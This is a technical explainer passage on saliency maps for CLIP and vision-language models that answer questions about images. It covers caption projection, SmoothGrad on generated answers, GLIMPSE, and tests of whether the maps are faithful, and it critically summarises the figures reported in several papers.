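The first term makes the dog appear in the cat map. Averaging over noise can't remove it, because the equation also holds for the averaged maps. Many programs rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which hides that the cat map may be much fainter. Showing both maps on one scale avoids this.

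The equation doesn't mean that the dog will always be highlighted, since the second term can cancel the first. Bilgiç and colleagues write that the angle between the captions directly controls the effect, but their correlations between caption similarity and highlighting for absent objects range from 0.18 to 0.35. Caption similarity therefore accounts for only 3% to 12% of the variation in that highlighting.

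The cat map isn't wrong as a gradient either, since a dog's fur and ears probably do raise the match with "cat". But reading the map as the place where CLIP detects a cat is a mistake. CLIP can also match an image to an unintended meaning of a caption. Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of unexpected features in CLIP models, many linked to words with several meanings, compound nouns or writing in the image. If the map for "crane" highlights a bird when the user meant the machine, it may still describe the model correctly.

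Bilgiç and colleagues propose to change the caption vector before making the map. Their method, orthogonal semantic projection, takes a list of related concepts and works in four steps:

1. Find the concept whose vector is most similar to the caption vector.
2. Subtract the part of the caption vector that this concept can account for.
3. Repeat with the remainder, each time removing everything that the chosen concepts can account for together.
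4. Scale what is left to length 1 and use it as the caption.

In the example, removing "dog" from "cat" leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1). The dog's share of the map is gone.

For the main experiment, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote a list of 40 concepts for each class: look-alikes, things that often appear in the same scene, and broader or narrower terms. These are the averages over nine combinations of method and model on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects:

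| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object, correct caption | 48.20 | 51.61 |
| Overlap with the object, absent-object caption | 40.12 | 40.27 |
| Ranking score (AUROC) | 70.65 | 75.52 |

The ranking score is the percentage chance that a pixel on the object in the correct caption's map has a higher value than a pixel from the background or from the absent object's map. This score clearly improved. By the overlap measure, the method improved the maps for correct captions but did not suppress the absent-object maps, which overlapped with the object as much as before.

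The gains also vary a lot. For LeGrad on CLIP, the ranking score rose only from 79.6 to 80.6, and it fell to 77.5 when the list consisted of ImageNet class names. For a simpler attention method, the score rose from 52.7 to 67.7. In a study with 200 people, the altered maps made it easier to tell which object the caption named. But the concept lists in that study contained only the two objects in the picture and one absent object, and a user who already knows what is in the picture needs the map less.

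The projection also makes the map less faithful, because the new map explains the match with an altered vector, not with the caption that CLIP scored. Subtracting the dog map from the cat map is simpler and explains an actual comparison between two captions. In the example, the dog's share becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so unless the second term outweighs it, the dog appears as evidence for "dog" over "cat".

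## Applying smoothed gradients to models that answer questions about images

Generative vision-language models, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, take an image and a question and write an answer, whereas CLIP can score a caption but can't write one.

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the most common design for models that answer questions about images. A vision encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image patches into vectors, and an adapter converts these to the format of the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives the converted vectors and the question's tokens as a single sequence, and its attention layers pass information between them.

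The language model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next one. If I is the image, Q the question and a₁, a₂, … the answer's tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

P(a | I, Q) = P(a₁ | I, Q) · P(a₂ | a₁, I, Q) · P(a₃ | a₁, a₂, I, Q) · …

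Every factor after the first depends on the words already written as well as on the image.

### Choosing a score and fixing the answer

SmoothGrad needs a single number to differentiate. For a yes/no question, the score of the first answer token is usually enough. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) likewise applies Integrated Gradients to the score of the predicted next token.

When the answer is a full sentence, it is natural to take the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The gradient of a log-probability fades when the model is almost certain. This is a weakness in a classifier, but here it usefully reduces the contribution of predictable tokens. For example, once the model has written "Leon", it is almost certain to continue with "ardo", so "ardo" adds little to the map. To compare two answers, one can take the gradient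 of the difference between their log-probabilities, as *GrAInS* does for preferred and rejected answers.

The answer has to stay the same for every noisy copy, as the class does in an ordinary SmoothGrad map. Noise can change what the model would write, so the program generates the answer once, from the clean image, and supplies that text with every copy. For each copy, it differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the noisy image, the question and the earlier answer tokens.

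Because the answer is already known, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. If the answer's log-probability is much lower on the noisy copies than on the clean image, σ is too high.

Some models also cut a large image into several crops. The noise should be added before cropping, so that crops have the same noise where they overlap. The usual cropping code also blocks gradients, so Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) had to rewrite it with differentiable operations for *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*

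With 50 noisy copies of the image, making a separate map for each token of a 40-token answer takes 50 × 40 = 2,000 backward passes. A single map for the tokens' summed log-probability takes only 50, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. At half a second per backward pass, that is 25 seconds instead of about 17 minutes. The single map can hide a region that makes one word more likely and another less likely, since the two effects cancel. A sensible compromise is to make the summed map first, then separate maps for the two or three most important words.

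### Answers that barely depend on the image

If someone asks what colour the grass is, the model may answer "green" without using the photograph. The gradient with respect to the pixels will be small but not zero, so a map rescaled to full brightness will still show vivid highlights.

One can check whether an answer depends on the image by computing the log-probability of the same answer with the image blanked out or blurred. If the log-probability of "gazelle" falls from −0.1 to −6, the word depends on the image. If it falls only to −0.2, the word barely depends on the image, and there is almost nothing for a saliency map to show. A blank image is an unusual input, so it is worth repeating the check with an unrelated photograph.

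Xing and colleagues compute this difference for every token. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 correctly attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, but names Van Gogh when the image is fully blurred. Blurring hardly changes the probabilities of "painting", "was", "by" or the later pieces of the painter's name, because the model can predict them from the preceding text. Xing and colleagues therefore build their score only from tokens whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold, leaving out the first token. In their tests on LLaVA-1.5, this gave only slightly better maps overall than using the whole answer.

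They also measured how often whole answers depend on the image. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions designed to be hard for models that use CLIP, completely blurring the image cut the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30% for a quarter of the questions. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, this happened for 3.3% of the questions. Even a 70% cut lowers the log-probability by only 1.2, or an average of 0.1 per token in a 12-token answer, so a long answer can count as dependent on the image even if most of its words barely depend on it.

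### Influence that passes through earlier words

Suppose the model writes "This is a gazelle. It lives in Africa." The word "Africa" may depend on the image only through the word "gazelle". If the model writes "gazelle" with probability p and "deer" otherwise, and follows them with "Africa" 90% and 20% of the time, the overall probability of "Africa" is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A change in the photograph that raises p by 0.1 therefore raises the probability of "Africa" by 0.07. But with the earlier words held fixed, the probability of "Africa" is 0.9 for any image, so the map for "Africa" is blank. The visual evidence appears instead in the maps for "gazelle" and for the summed log-probability.

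This matters most for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found, partly by intervening in the models, that the image mainly influences the early text and that later reasoning relies increasingly on the words already written. A map for the final "yes" could then be nearly empty even though the image determined the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) proposes tracing the influence back through the intermediate words. It also warns that ranking image and text tokens together can place the visual evidence too low.

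In *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, Chen, Tan and Shen (2026) show that the map for a word can change with the words before it. In their example, a map for the "neck" of a duck highlights the wing. They treat this dependence as contamination and compute the map from the image and the target word alone. On a dataset of labelled object parts, their method put 9.7% of the map's total on the right part, compared with 8.5% for the next best method. The new map shows where the image matches the word "neck", but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that word in a particular answer. An accurate explanation would have to include the earlier words if they influenced the answer.

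### GLIMPSE

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, adapts the attention-and-gradient method of Chefer and colleagues to whole answers. It works in five steps:

1. Generate the answer, then run one backward pass per answer token to get the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight.
2. Combine each layer's attention weights with their gradients as Chefer and colleagues do, but give more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive.
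3. Combine the layers into one relevance map per token. Layers with larger gradients count more, and so do later layers.
4. Weight each token by its probability times its average relevance to the question, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Add up the weighted maps of all the tokens.

For instance, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and question relevances of 0.2 and 0.1, the products are 0.18 and 0.05 and the weights are 0.78 and 0.22.

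Neither factor in the fourth step measures whether the token depends on the image. A word that the model can predict from the text alone has a high probability, so it can get a large weight. The blurred-image comparison of Xing and colleagues is a better basis for choosing tokens.

Shen tested GLIMPSE on a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, using questions for which at least three people had marked the relevant parts of the image. In the removal tests, a score of 1 corresponds to the log-likelihood of the answer with the full image and 0 to its log-likelihood with a blurred one. These are the results when up to 30% of the patches are removed or restored:

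| Map | Rank correlation with people's maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| People's maps | | 0.589 | 0.502 |

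GLIMPSE clearly beats the other automatic methods, but the human maps do even better on both removal tests, although they contain no information about the network. A map can therefore do well on these tests by marking where the answer is in the picture, without showing how the model found it.

The results also depend heavily on the settings. Without the extra weight for later layers, GLIMPSE's agreement with people was worse than chance. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results, so tuning may account for some of GLIMPSE's lead.

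The maps can still suggest why an answer was wrong. When the model called a men's restroom unisex, GLIMPSE highlighted the sinks but not the urinal. Covering the sinks and asking the question again would test whether they led to the wrong answer.

### Grad-CAM, chart maps and optimised masks

Cheng and colleagues apply Grad-CAM to LLaVA on surgical images by differentiating the score of one answer token with respect to features in the language model's last layer. They call the result a soft measure of interpretability because it may show where the model focuses but not how it reasons. LLaVA's maps matched the instruments and moving tissue less well than the maps from the general image–text matching models.

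They also conclude from two analyses that such models rely too much on text. The text's share was 91% to 92% for each of six word pieces when measured by attention weights. In the other analysis, which looks for causal links between tokens, it was 78% for "cutting" but 33% or less for the other five. These figures hardly support the conclusion that both analyses show the same problem.

Dong and Crisan made maps for four open models answering questions about charts. They multiply attention by gradients, as GLIMPSE does, but make a separate map for each word of the question. They take the gradient of the sum of the highest token scores at each position in the sequence of image and question tokens. Only the last position predicts the start of the answer, so the gradient mostly reflects predictions made at other positions.

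Their maps varied with the word and the layer, and they describe interpreting the maps as "more of an art than a science". In one case, ChartGemma, a model trained on charts, had to name the city whose metro has the most stations. The map highlighted Shanghai, the correct answer, but the model answered Beijing, so a highlight in the right place doesn't mean that the model used the information correctly.

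Xing and colleagues instead optimise a mask so that the answer's score falls as much as possible when the highlighted pixels are removed and stays high when only those pixels remain. Extra terms keep the mask small and smooth. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, the method had a deletion score of 0.366 and an insertion score of 0.811, compared with 0.679 and 0.441 for Grad-CAM. The comparison favours the mask because the method optimises almost exactly what the test measures.

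A search takes 7.4 seconds per image on average but can need a lot of memory. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) reports 96.9 GB for this kind of method on a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, and 17.7 GB for its own method.

### Do the maps follow the visual evidence?

The strongest doubts come from a study of chest X-rays. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, by hiding each of 256 image patches in turn and measuring how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They correlated these changes with six kinds of heatmap. For the base model, the correlations were −0.26 for attention weights, −0.24 for attention times gradient and −0.28 for Integrated Gradients, so the patches that these maps ranked highest tended to matter slightly less than the others.

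LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, showed a positive correlation of 0.14. But it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost no effect of the image for a saliency map to explain.

These results are a good reason not to trust such heatmaps on appearance alone, but they are less conclusive than they look. Hiding one patch at a time misses evidence that several patches share. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation for attention weights was slightly positive, about 0.06. Sadanandan and Behzadan use two X-ray classifiers to show that their tests can detect a good map, but they do not report the correlation between the classifiers' maps and the effects of hiding patches. Only 20.9% of one classifier's map fell inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as MedGemma's best result, 21.4%.

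*AnswerMap* (2026) gives a more favourable result for gradients on everyday images. It covers the top eight cells of an 8 × 8 grid with grey, asks the question again, and counts how many correct answers change. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about text in images (TextVQA) and general questions (GQA):

| Cells covered | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Top attention weights, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
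| Top cells, Chefer and colleagues | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Top cells, hiding one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Top cells, AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |

The gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues did far better than random cells, while attention weights did worse than random cells on GQA. Evidence in everyday photographs, such as a street sign, is often compact, so it may be easier to find than signs of disease in an X-ray.

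Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the test details differ. Shen restores patches to a blurred image, while *Saliency-R1* (2026) restores them to a blank one. When Xing and colleagues tested their method with a blank image instead of a blurred one, its insertion score on MMVP fell from 0.811 to 0.644. Some tests also use only part of the deletion curve. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) removes at most 30% of the image because larger holes make it too unnatural. It also keeps the earlier answer words fixed. Chen and colleagues add that a stable map is not necessarily faithful, which is as true for these models as for classifiers.

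Another problem with maps of a model's internal image tokens is that the tokens are only loosely tied to their patches, as in CLIP. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) proposes extra training that strengthens this tie, but the training changes the model. SmoothGrad avoids the problem by differentiating back to the pixels.

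### What noise averaging has and hasn't shown

There seems to be no published test of whether SmoothGrad improves pixel maps for generated answers. The closest comparison, in *GrAInS*, uses Llama-3.1-8B, a language model without images. It picks the three most influential tokens in each of 50 examples, uses them to work out a correction to the model's internal values, and measures accuracy after the correction:

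| Tokens chosen by | Average accuracy on three text tasks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 59.8% |

Smoothing improved on the plain gradient in all three tasks. This suggests that smoothing finds more useful tokens, but the results don't show whether a map of an image is faithful.

*Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) adds noise to images and averages the gradients of a driving-action score with respect to attention weights. It then combines the average with the attention. The score is for one of a fixed set of actions, so the study doesn't address generated answers, where noise can change the sentence and each word depends on earlier ones.

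Shen also reports no randomisation tests for GLIMPSE, and *Playing the network backward* runs them only on image classifiers. For a generative model, scrambling the vision encoder and the language model separately could show which of them the map depends on. A removal test of SmoothGrad should compare it with the plain gradient, random patches and a map from another image, while keeping the answer fixed.

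### Models without public weights

SmoothGrad needs a model's weights to compute gradients, and the weights of most leading commercial models aren't public. Dong and Crisan could measure the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini on charts but couldn't make SmoothGrad maps for either model.

*AnswerMap* needs only the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no", and it includes maps made with GPT-6-sol through its API. It divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, then uses 16 queries to show the model one row or column at a time and ask whether the object in question is there. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column, so a cell with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72.

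Multiplying rows by columns can create false highlights. If there is one gazelle in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the model answers "yes" for both rows and both columns, so the map highlights all four corners. The map also shows where the model can recognise a gazelle when given one strip at a time, which may not be the part of the image it used to answer the original question.

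In principle, Stein's formula can be used to estimate a smoothed gradient from a model's outputs alone, provided the interface returns the probability of a fixed answer. Mapping every pixel would take far too many queries. Dividing the image into 64 blocks and adding one random brightness shift to each would reduce the number to perhaps a few hundred, and would give a coarse map of how lightening or darkening each block affects the answer.
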